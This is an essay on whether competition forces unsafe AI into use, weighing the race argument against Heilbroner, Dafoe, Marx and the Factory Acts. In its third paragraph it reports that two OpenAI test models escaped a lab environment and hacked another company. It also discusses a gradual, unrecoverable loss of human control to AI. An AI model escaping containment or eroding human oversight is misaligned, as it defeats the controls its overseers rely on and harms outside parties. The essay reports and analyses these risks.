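# Does competition force unsafe AI? Economic determinism in arguments about AI risk

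## The argument that competition will force unsafe AI into use

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include the claim that competition will push companies and countries to put unsafe or highly autonomous AI into use, even if the people who run them would rather not. Companies compete for customers and investors, and countries compete for wealth and military power. The claim (the race premise, for short) is a kind of determinism, in which circumstances determine what happens and the wishes of any one person, company or government make little difference.

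People inside the industry make a version of this argument. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need more time. But they said that every company and every country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world has no tools for slowing everybody at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

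The request was modest, since the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also disagreed about whether slowing down would help. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing was extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In its reply, quoted by Reuters in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI accepted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

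The signatories have experienced the competitive pressure themselves, which gives their testimony weight. Their testimony is also convenient for them, because a company that is forced to race is less to blame for what it releases.

### The four premises

Behind the sentence about competitive pressure lies an argument with four premises.

1. The payoff premise: cutting safety, or handing more decisions to AI, gives a competitor an advantage.
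2. The displacement premise: those who hold back lose so much ground that their restraint makes no difference.
3. The no-coordination premise: neither agreement nor law will stop the competitors in time.
4. The close-rival premise: there are rivals near enough, and trying hard enough, for the pressure to be real.

Conclusion: unsafe or highly autonomous AI goes into use, whatever the individuals involved prefer.

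Each premise rules out one way that companies could avoid putting unsafe AI into use. If safety measures brought no competitive disadvantage, a company could simply adopt them. If rivals did not fill the gap, a company could reduce the supply of a dangerous product by refusing to build it. (Holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same is called unilateral restraint.) If rivals could bind one another by contract, statute or treaty, they could all slow down together. If no rival were close, the leader could take its time. The argument needs all four premises, so someone who rejects one can accept the others and still reject the conclusion.

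Leo Gao of OpenAI takes roughly that position. In a comment on the statement, he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that the world must therefore coordinate to slow the race. He accepts that each actor is under pressure but hopes that the no-coordination premise is false. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the companies similarly in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). He writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. He adds a source of pressure that has little to do with rivals' products. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their leaders called for a slowdown.

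### Harm to the competitors and harm to outsiders

Two ideas from economics carry much of the argument, and people often run them together.

A collective-action problem arises when each party acts sensibly on its own, but together they produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready in June, and each would like three more months to test it. If both wait until September, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, the other takes its customers over the summer. Neither company knows what the other will do, so both release in June and end up worse off than if both had waited. Martin reports that the AI companies see their own position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective-action problem.

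An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims are harmed, but that harm adds nothing to the cost of developing the product. Companies have even less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

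Even a monopolist would spend too little on preventing harm to strangers, because that harm is an externality. So a company's skimping on safety is not enough to show that competition forced it to. We also need to compare its behavior with what it would have done without competitors. Externalities and collective-action problems also need different remedies. Companies stuck in a collective-action problem want a way out and would sign an agreement if they trusted it. Companies that impose harm on strangers could agree with one another to go on doing so, so the strangers would need a government, a court or an insurer on their side.

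Unsafe AI could harm both outsiders and the companies that build it. One specialist surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that a developer stands to gain trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but would face no liability if the same AI caused human extinction. Extinction would be the largest possible externality, but it would also kill the developers' own employees, which gives each company a reason to fear the others' recklessness.

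### Likely, hard to avoid, inevitable

The claim that competition will "force" an outcome can mean that the outcome is likely, hard to avoid, or inevitable. A likely outcome will probably happen if people go on as they are, though there may be an easy remedy that nobody has tried. An outcome is hard to avoid if the ways to avoid it require great sacrifice or work only when many parties act together. It is inevitable if no choice open to anybody would change it. A string of careless product launches would be good evidence that an outcome is likely but hardly any evidence that it is inevitable. One realistic way to avoid the outcome, even a very demanding one, would show that it is not inevitable, though it could still be hard to avoid.

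*Pacing the Frontier* commits its signatories only to the view that competition makes unsafe AI "hard to avoid". It asks for tools to slow AI development, which would make little sense if nothing could slow it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes much closer to inevitability. It mathematically models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as capable humans. Each player chooses between waiting and deploying. A catastrophe would hit every player, whoever caused it, so the loss appears in the same form in everyone's payoffs. The loss therefore cancels out of the equation for the point where a player is indifferent between waiting and deploying, and the size of the catastrophe has no bearing on the choice. The remaining factor, fear that the other side will move first, drives both sides into the race.

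The argument depends on the cancellation, which holds if catastrophe is about as probable when a player waits as when it deploys, for instance because somebody else will deploy anyway. A player whose own pause makes disaster less probable has a reason to pause that does not cancel. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents another model, in which a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own incentive to avoid disaster. Two evenly matched firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race once they are well past it. The two models of the race give quite different answers because they make different assumptions about the effect of holding back.

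Martin describes another reason people see the technology as inevitable, a "collective fatalism" in the industry which holds that if a technology can be invented, someone will eventually invent it. This belief does not depend on competition, since it could be true even if there were only one AI company, given enough time. It is also compatible with a delay of a few years, which may be exactly what advocates of pacing want.

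### When a premise is only partly true

Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the premises were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a close rival makes each saved week more valuable and also makes an agreement harder to trust. Without assumptions about how the premises are related, the joint chance could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. It cannot exceed 80 because four claims are never more probable together than the least probable of them is alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in an argument about AI catastrophe needs its own support, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole chain.

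*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly supports the payoff premise. In its laboratory game, players who lagged behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. But the game's rules gave the unsafe option a speed advantage. In a real market, some safety work is profitable because customers dislike products that fail or leak their data, so competition would mainly eliminate the precautions that buyers cannot see.

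The displacement premise is the easiest to quantify. If a company with 30 per cent of a market refuses to sell a risky product, and its rivals take two-thirds of its customers, the product ends up with 90 per cent of the market instead of 100. The company gives up a lot for a small reduction, but the premise implies no reduction at all. Similarly, a law that arrives late, or binds only some competitors, still shortens the period in which unsafe systems run unchecked.

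A company six months ahead of its closest rival can test its system for five months and still release first. The size of the lead between countries is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that American politicians already speak of a race with China, but argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. If they are right, the pressure on an American company comes mostly from other American companies.

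Moderate premises like these support only a weaker conclusion, roughly that AI goes into use somewhat sooner and with somewhat less testing than its makers would like. People tolerate that in most technologies. Whether they should tolerate it in AI depends on how bad the worst failures could be, and we can't infer that from the race premise.

### Less tested, or more autonomous

The conclusion also covers two possible effects of competition. Competition might make AI less tested, because a company shortens its evaluations or drops a safeguard to ship before a rival. Or it might make AI more autonomous, because a company, a ministry or an army saves time and staff costs by letting a system act without waiting for a person.

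A chatbot released in a hurry may be poorly tested but able only to talk, while a thoroughly tested system may run a bank's lending with nobody reviewing its decisions. Skipping a test saves a few weeks once, whereas delegation saves time and wages every day the system runs, so the pressure to delegate lasts long after the launch. Better safety methods may weaken the temptation to skip tests by making testing cheaper, but strengthen the temptation to delegate by making systems more reliable. Rendall and colleagues have a related worry that apparent success in aligning AI with human aims could make governments and companies complacent.

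War is the starkest example of pressure towards autonomy. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, so states might delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several nations have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment. A weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

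The process could also happen more slowly, without a war. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which consequential authority passes to AI, people gradually lose real influence, and the means of taking it back disappear. They stress that delegation alone does not cause this outcome, since people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that competition leads to permanent loss of control therefore has to show that it destroys those safeguards too.

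### How seriously specialists take the claim

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 experts completed all three. Of the 24 risks listed, the experts rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics", meaning that AI developers or states in a race develop and deploy systems rapidly and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone ones. This is the version of the race premise in which competition leads to less testing. The survey listed the delegation of key decisions to AI as a separate risk, under the loss of human agency.

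For each risk, the experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. In the business-as-usual scenario, companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further precautions specific to AI. Under that scenario, the experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the probability of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6.

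In a second scenario, where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the probability fell from 16.6 to about 7 per cent. This drop is better evidence about the race premise than the 16.6 per cent estimate, because experts who believed that nothing could restrain competitors would have had no reason to cut their estimate by more than half. It is unclear which efforts the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the scenario short, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

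The absolute numbers may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and the researchers cite evidence that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics did not reach the top five. Even if the 16.6 per cent estimate is accurate, catastrophe from competition is far from inevitable.

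In the written comments, one expert expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when people inside the firm thought outsized harm was probable, as happened with cars and chemicals. This expert expected the pressure to be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. Another thought the industry could reduce this pressure without much difficulty, because no developer wants to cause AI's equivalent of the 1979 American nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Developers could set up a mutual insurance company, police one another through it and agree on minimum standards. "It only requires a little bit of coordination," this expert wrote, though they were less certain about the international level.

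## Determinism about technology and determinism about incentives

The expert who thought a mutual insurance company could calm the AI industry assumed that the pressure comes from how the industry is organised, and that reorganising it would therefore relieve the pressure. The fatalists Martin describes would expect no relief, because they think someone will invent whatever can be invented.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Economic determinism is the view that economic structure and incentives, rather than individual choices, determine what happens. People who call AI unstoppable often switch from one to the other. The difference matters because a law can change an incentive but can't change what is physically possible.

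### Heilbroner's soft determinism

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) started from Karl Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether it determines the kind of society that uses it.

Heilbroner cautiously agreed that technology develops in a set order. Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and big leaps are rare. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought that scientists could predict in general terms what would be technically possible 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed this regularity to the limits on what each age knows and can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but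 it was an expensive toy. A useful engine needed large iron cylinders cast to a tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. It also needed industries that could supply the parts, which took a long time and a lot of capital to build. Heilbroner said that this evidence made his hypothesis plausible but fell well short of proving it.

Heilbroner claimed less about society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive when the machinery starts and managers to supervise them, but its technology doesn't determine who owns it. The Soviet Union used much the same machines as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. Heilbroner recommended a "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. In his version, machines strongly shape how people organise production but leave much else open.

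He then asked why people keep returning to the idea of unstoppable technology when its extreme versions are so easy to refute. He answered that once a market system was in place, market considerations largely decided which inventions caught on and how far they spread, and the prevailing belief in laissez-faire held back the political controls that might have softened the effects. Technology therefore felt like an impersonal force to the people living through these changes. He concluded that technological determinism is a problem of an age of "high capitalism and low socialism", when technical change has broken loose and the agencies that could guide it are "still rudimentary". A socialist economy bent on maximum output or minimum cost would have the same problem.

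On this account, the necessity lasts only until people build much stronger public control over technology than existed in 1967. The AI employees in *Pacing the Frontier* complained that the world has no tools for slowing everybody at once, which is close to the condition Heilbroner described. Historians have mostly been less willing than he was to grant technology a logic of its own. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints Heilbroner's article, writes that those who study the origins of technologies closely generally see them as social products that democracies can control.

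### Dafoe's mechanism

Heilbroner says little about how a market overrides somebody who would rather not adopt a new machine. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. Critics of determinism had said that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Explaining his idea in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

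The spread of farming makes a good illustration, because Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after the agricultural revolution. That makes it hard to explain farming as something everybody wanted. In a simplified version, the mechanism runs like this:

1. Variation. People learn that they can plant crops. Some bands do it, some try it and give up, and most go on foraging.
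2. Competition. The farmers and the foragers want the same land. Farmers can feed more people on it, so they have more workers and more fighters.
3. Loss of ground. The foragers either take up farming to keep pace or lose their land to people who already have.
4. Convergence. After enough time nearly everyone farms, including the descendants of people who thought it a miserable way to live.

In this story, farming can replace foraging even if nobody wants that outcome and crops have no tendency of their own to spread. The foragers were free to keep foraging and did, but the people who farmed ended up with the land.

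The mechanism needs certain conditions, and for Dafoe the most important is the scale at which one looks. Social constructivists, who study how particular people shaped particular inventions, find arguments, dead ends and rival designs, and conclude that the result could have been different. Dafoe accepts this for a workshop over a few years, with the bicycle as an example, but more regular patterns appear across many societies and long periods. Competition must also be strong enough that those who hold back lose something they can't do without. An isolated or sheltered group can develop differently for a long time.

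The race premise meets these conditions only in part. Competition among frontier developers is strong, but the premise is about a handful of companies and decisions that take weeks or months. At that scale, Dafoe would expect to find people making real choices. You can accept his theory and still believe that a particular model could have stayed in testing longer.

Dafoe's career suggests that he believes something like this. He told 80,000 Hours that he left the research centre he had founded and joined DeepMind to advise its leaders because, at pivotal moments in history, a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. When asked about the complaint that talk of inevitability robs citizens of their power to imagine alternatives, he answered that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of where the system will resist change, so that they can direct their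 effort where it will have a lasting effect.

### Changing the institutions, then the technology

We can tell which kind of determinism the race premise relies on by varying the institutions and the technology separately, at least in a thought experiment. Suppose an AI system can settle insurance claims, and its developers think it needs three more months of testing. We can then keep the system the same and change the industry around it.

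A monopolist can wait without losing customers to a rival, so waiting costs it three months of revenue, some of which it will recover later. It may still skip tests that would protect only outsiders. A cartel of three sellers could agree to wait, and would want to if a failure would hurt all of them, though each would be tempted to cheat. In a regulated market, an inspector who checks every seller removes the advantage of skipping tests, and the sellers compete on price and quality instead. With many rivals, no rules, and buyers who can't tell a tested system from an untested one, whoever ships first gets the customers. The same system would be tested under some of these arrangements but not others, as an economic determinist would predict.

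Autonomy is different. A monopolist also saves wages by letting the system settle claims without a clerk, so it would probably delegate even with no competitors. Heilbroner's cost-minimising socialist planner would do the same. Competition matters when the owner doesn't want to delegate. A monopolist can afford to keep the clerks, but a firm with thin margins and automated rivals may not be able to. Competition therefore explains why reluctant owners have to automate, but much of the automation would happen without it.

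Suppose the market is still unregulated and has many rivals, but the technology is different. If testing takes two days, a company gains almost nothing by skipping it. If buyers can easily see whether a system has passed its tests, shipping an untested one loses sales. If the system's mistakes cost more than the clerks' wages, delegating the clerks' work to it loses money. Competition is as strong as before in all these cases, but it doesn't pressure anyone to do anything unsafe.

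The outcome depends on both technology and institutions, as Dafoe's picture of the door suggests. Technology determines which practices are profitable, and institutions determine whether people who decline a profitable practice can survive. Within the race premise, the payoff premise is largely about technology, and the no-coordination premise is entirely about institutions. Laws and agreements change institutions directly, but engineers can also change the payoff, for instance by making tests faster.

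Heilbroner gives a fairly clean historical example of institutions determining whether a technique takes hold. The system of interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then, independently, in England, but it took root in neither because it lacked government interest or market demand. The same system succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

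Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are not a clean example of the opposite case, in which the institutions stay the same and the technology changes. Governments restrained nuclear power, and many of the same governments stockpiled nuclear weapons, but the institutions differed as well. A reactor competes with coal and gas under a single government that can regulate all of them, whereas a warhead is a response to a rival state, and no government stands above both states. Because the technology and the kind of competition change together, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

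### "The future of AI is already written"

The nuclear comparison comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and their essay is among the most uncompromising statements of determinism about AI. They write that the course of civilisation is already fixed, to a first approximation, by "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Their argument therefore draws on both technology and incentives.

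1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. You can't invent the telescope before you can grind lenses. This is a claim about technology.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. This is also about technology.
3. Isolated societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. This claim mixes the two, since nature limits what works while common needs supply the motive.
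4. Efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is a claim about incentives.
5. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage over AI that assists them. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a claim about what the technology can do, which then feeds the incentive in step 4.

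Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to bring it about. They also think full automation is desirable.

The first three steps concern invention. Even if they are all true, they don't show that anyone has to use an invention, much less use it before testing it. The race premise rests on steps 4 and 5. The steps on invention do affect the displacement premise, though, because a company that declines to invent something achieves little if three others are about to invent it.

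Barnett and colleagues rely on the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that multiple independent discoveries are the dominant pattern in science. Heilbroner had cited the same work in 1967. But famous examples of simultaneous discovery don't show how common it is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure its frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a rate of roughly 2.5 per cent over a project's whole life. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, separate teams were independently working on closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first amounted to about 0.02 per cent of patents.

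If the chance that somebody else publishes a dropped idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. Isolation also seems to affect what scientists study. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped citing each other, and the subjects of their papers drifted apart year by year. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

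They weaken the claim about AI much less. New Things Under the Sun also finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big, and few ideas are more widely expected to be big than AI agents that can do whole jobs.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the essay's third step using the essay's own example. The Aztecs knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never used it for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never hitched them to anything. If he is right, a society can have an efficient solution for centuries without using it. Dafoe's mechanism can explain this fairly easily, because it requires at least one competitor to adopt the wheel and gain from it, and none of the Aztecs' neighbours did. The example is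 harder to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place.

Drago then points out that the claim narrows over the essay, from all technologies to those that confer an overwhelming advantage. He calls the result unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people did without can't have been decisive. The claim does risk becoming unfalsifiable, but his charge is a little too strong. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it doesn't refute them because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an edge. That reason doesn't depend on whether countries banned cloning. The claim can be tested if someone estimates the size and speed of a technology's advantage before checking whether it was banned.

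In their narrower rule, Barnett and colleagues claim only that humanity cannot forgo a technology entirely. They allow that delaying it or regulating its use may be possible. Someone who wants AI companies to test their systems properly, or wants a person to approve each decision, is asking only for regulated use.

Barnett and colleagues attribute the restraint on nuclear power to the ready availability of coal, oil and gas. Drago's main positive argument is that people can create such substitutes deliberately. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a reasonable price, but governments and investors funded renewable energy until it could compete. He wants the same for AI that assists workers, and thinks it could improve faster than AI that replaces them because it has more potential customers. This is his main disagreement with Barnett and colleagues. If a person in the loop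 always slows the work down, subsidies for assistive AI only delay the replacement of workers, but if people go on adding something, assistive AI could become the cheaper option, as renewables did in energy. Drago's case relied partly on the clumsiness of AI agents in 2025, so it gets weaker as agents improve, and he admits that he can't guarantee success. Each side also has a company to promote. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI aligned to individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job.

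Drago responds to that invitation by arguing that nobody needs to recruit for the inevitable. This is not quite fair, since Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten or delay automation, and if Barnett and colleagues want it sooner, recruiting makes sense. Drago's stronger point is that an incentive to do something doesn't remove the blame for doing it.

Other critics object that the essay treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Past bans failed under the institutions of their time, and people have built new institutions before. The objection follows from Heilbroner's view that technological determinism is a problem of a period when society has only weak control over technology. It gives a reason to doubt that coordination must fail, but no reason to expect that better institutions will arrive in time.

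Even people who accept most of the essay's determinism can doubt its conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described "technodeterminist" agrees that one can predict much about a society from how it produces things. Rice needs shared irrigation, for example, and wheat suits family farms. But where Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream running down to the valley floor, the writer replies that plenty of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years, and that the Amish still exist.

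How a change happens matters even if the change is inevitable. On this view, Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Speeding up automation gives societies less time to prepare, which raises every risk that automation brings. This critic doesn't want the United States to halt AI progress on its own, and accepts that delay does harm, including the deaths that better technology would have prevented. But a company that chooses to go faster still has to show that the speed is worth the risk, and Barnett and colleagues spend only a few sentences on the benefits.

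## Marx on competition as an outside force on each capitalist

Heilbroner started from Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, which is about technology. Marx's theory of competition is much closer to the race premise. In that theory, a manufacturer who is content with his present methods has to give them up because a competitor has found cheaper ones.

### The manufacturer who doubles his output

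In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx illustrates the theory with an imaginary workshop, using shillings (s) of twelve pence (d). He assumes that a product's value depends on the labour time it normally takes to make, including the labour that went into the materials. In his example, an hour of labour adds 6d of value, so a twelve-hour day adds 6s. If the worker is paid 5s for that day, the employer keeps 1s, which Marx calls surplus value and regards as the source of profit.

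In Marx's example, a worker makes 12 articles a day. Each uses up 6 pence (6d) of materials and equipment and carries 6d of new value, so it sells for 1 shilling (1s, or 12d). Then one manufacturer finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each still uses up 6d of materials and equipment, but the day's 6s of new value is spread over twice as many articles, so each is worth only 9d when made his way. The going price is still 1s because the other manufacturers use the old method. He has twice as many articles to sell and needs more customers, so he charges 10d.

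| | Articles per day | Price | Sales | Materials and equipment | Wages | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, before the change | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| New method, first user | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Old method, at the new price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | loses 1s |
| New method, used by everyone | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The first two rows are Marx's own figures, and the arithmetic is right: the innovator's daily profit triples. (Marx says that the article "costs" 1s before and 9d after, but both sums include the employer's profit. What the employer pays out per article falls from 11d to 8½d.)

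Marx doesn't work out the last two rows, but they follow from his numbers. A competitor who keeps the old method and matches the price of 10d loses 1s a day. He may dislike the new method or think it bad for his workers, but he can't go on losing money. This is what Marx means by a "coercive law of competition" that forces the others to adopt the method. Once they all have, the price falls to 9d, the innovator loses his extra profit, and every employer makes 1s a day again. Anyone who then returned to the old method would lose money.

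The labour theory of value has few defenders among economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one objection, that you could just as well build a corn theory of value, in which corn alone creates more value than it costs. But the pressure on the rivals doesn't depend on the theory, only on a cheaper method and customers who prefer a lower price. A 1720 pamphlet that Marx quotes, written in defence of the East India trade, says that a labour-saving method creates in others "a kind of necessity and emulation" to use it or invent something like it.

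Marx thought that the drive for surplus value comes from the nature of capital, not from competition. He thought competition makes each employer feel that drive as a motive of his own. He compares competition to the apparent movements of the planets, which make sense only to someone who knows their real movements. On this view, a monopolist would feel less pressure but would still want surplus value.

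### The potters who asked for a law

A better machine makes shirts cheaper, and the buyers gain. Marx's chapter on the working day deals with a less innocent way of cutting costs: making people, including children, work longer. One factory owner said that ten extra minutes a day would earn him a thousand pounds a year.

Marx notes that employers would seem to have a common interest in a normal working day, because exhausted workers die young and somebody has to raise and train their replacements. But as long as new workers kept arriving from the countryside and Ireland, each employer could leave the problem to the others. Marx compares them to investors in a swindle, who all know that the crash will come but hope that it will fall on a neighbour. He concludes that the outcome doesn't depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition confronts each one with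 "external coercive laws".

Marx's best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" to limit the hours of children and others. They said they deplored the evils of the trade but couldn't prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", though they didn't claim to have tried one. In Marx's other example, the mill-owners of Blackburn did agree to shorten hours for a fixed period when cotton became expensive. The period ended around November 1871. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the drop in production to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

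The workers were in a similar position. The factory inspector Leonard Horner asked men working 12 to 15 hours a day why they did it, and most told him they would much rather work ten hours for less pay. But so many people were out of work that if they refused the longer hours, others would take their places at once. Marx therefore describes a legal limit on hours as something workers need to stop themselves from individually accepting bad bargains.

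The potters may have had mixed motives. They were big firms, and a law that raised costs might have hurt their smaller rivals more. People now suspect AI companies that ask for regulation of the same motive. In Blackburn, though, the small firms wanted the law. At least some employers of both sizes preferred a rule for everybody to the freedom to undercut one another.

### Fifty years of Factory Acts

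Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833, long before the potters wrote to it. It provided no money to enforce them, and Marx calls them a dead letter.

The Act of 1833 covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills. Children aged 9 to 13 could work at most 8 hours a day, and young people aged 13 to 18 at most 12, between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night. Employers could start, stop and resume each child's hours at any time in that period. They soon invented a relay system, moving children about so often that no inspector could tell how long anyone had worked. Competition gave the owners who obeyed the Act a reason to want it enforced, and some of them flooded Parliament with complaints about competitors who broke it.

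Parliament passed an Act in 1844 to stop the relays, and another in 1847 that cut the working day to ten hours for women and young people from May 1848. Many employers openly defied it, and local magistrates, who were often mill-owners themselves, acquitted them. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge, sitting as a magistrate, acquitted another spinner who had used a relay scheme that Eskrigge had designed. Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act made the ban on relays meaningless.

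Workers held threatening meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, and in August 1850 Parliament passed a compromise. The working day for women and young people rose from 10 hours to 10½ on weekdays, but all of it had to fall between six in the morning and six in the evening, with the same mealtimes for everyone. An inspector could now detect a violation by finding them at work at seven in the evening. That ended the relays, and in practice it limited men's hours too, because most mills couldn't run without the women and children. Some owners still stole a few minutes at each end of the day and at every meal. Inspectors calculated that this gained an owner 27 working days a year, and that the fines were low enough to leave a profit.

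The employers had warned that without relays the ten-hour law would cost Britain its industrial supremacy, but Marx reports that the regulated industries grew remarkably between 1853 and 1860 while the health of their workers improved. In 1855 an inspector found that Prussian factory workers put in at least ten hours a week more than English ones. British mills were therefore not driven out of business by keeping shorter hours than a foreign competitor. Britain had a long lead in machinery, though, and a country without that lead might have lost more trade.

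After an official commission on children's employment reported in 1863, Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts, as the 26 firms had asked. But others had built the system that the firms wanted extended. Marx gives most of the credit to the workers' movement, which had campaigned for a ten-hour working day since the 1830s. Manufacturers who needed workers' support against the tariffs on imported grain helped the movement, and so did landowners who wanted revenge on the manufacturers after the tariffs were repealed. Law succeeded where private goodwill had failed against competition, once people outside the competition wanted it badly enough and somebody paid for inspectors.

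### Was Marx a technological determinist?

In *Capital*, then, Marx attributes the spread of machines to competition between owners and the fall in working hours to people organising. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the hand-mill line, which he wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. A few lines earlier, he writes that people produce their social relations just as much as they produce linen. He also says that when people acquire new productive forces, they change their way of earning a living, and with it all their social relations. The passage can be read as saying either that technology shapes social relations or that people do.

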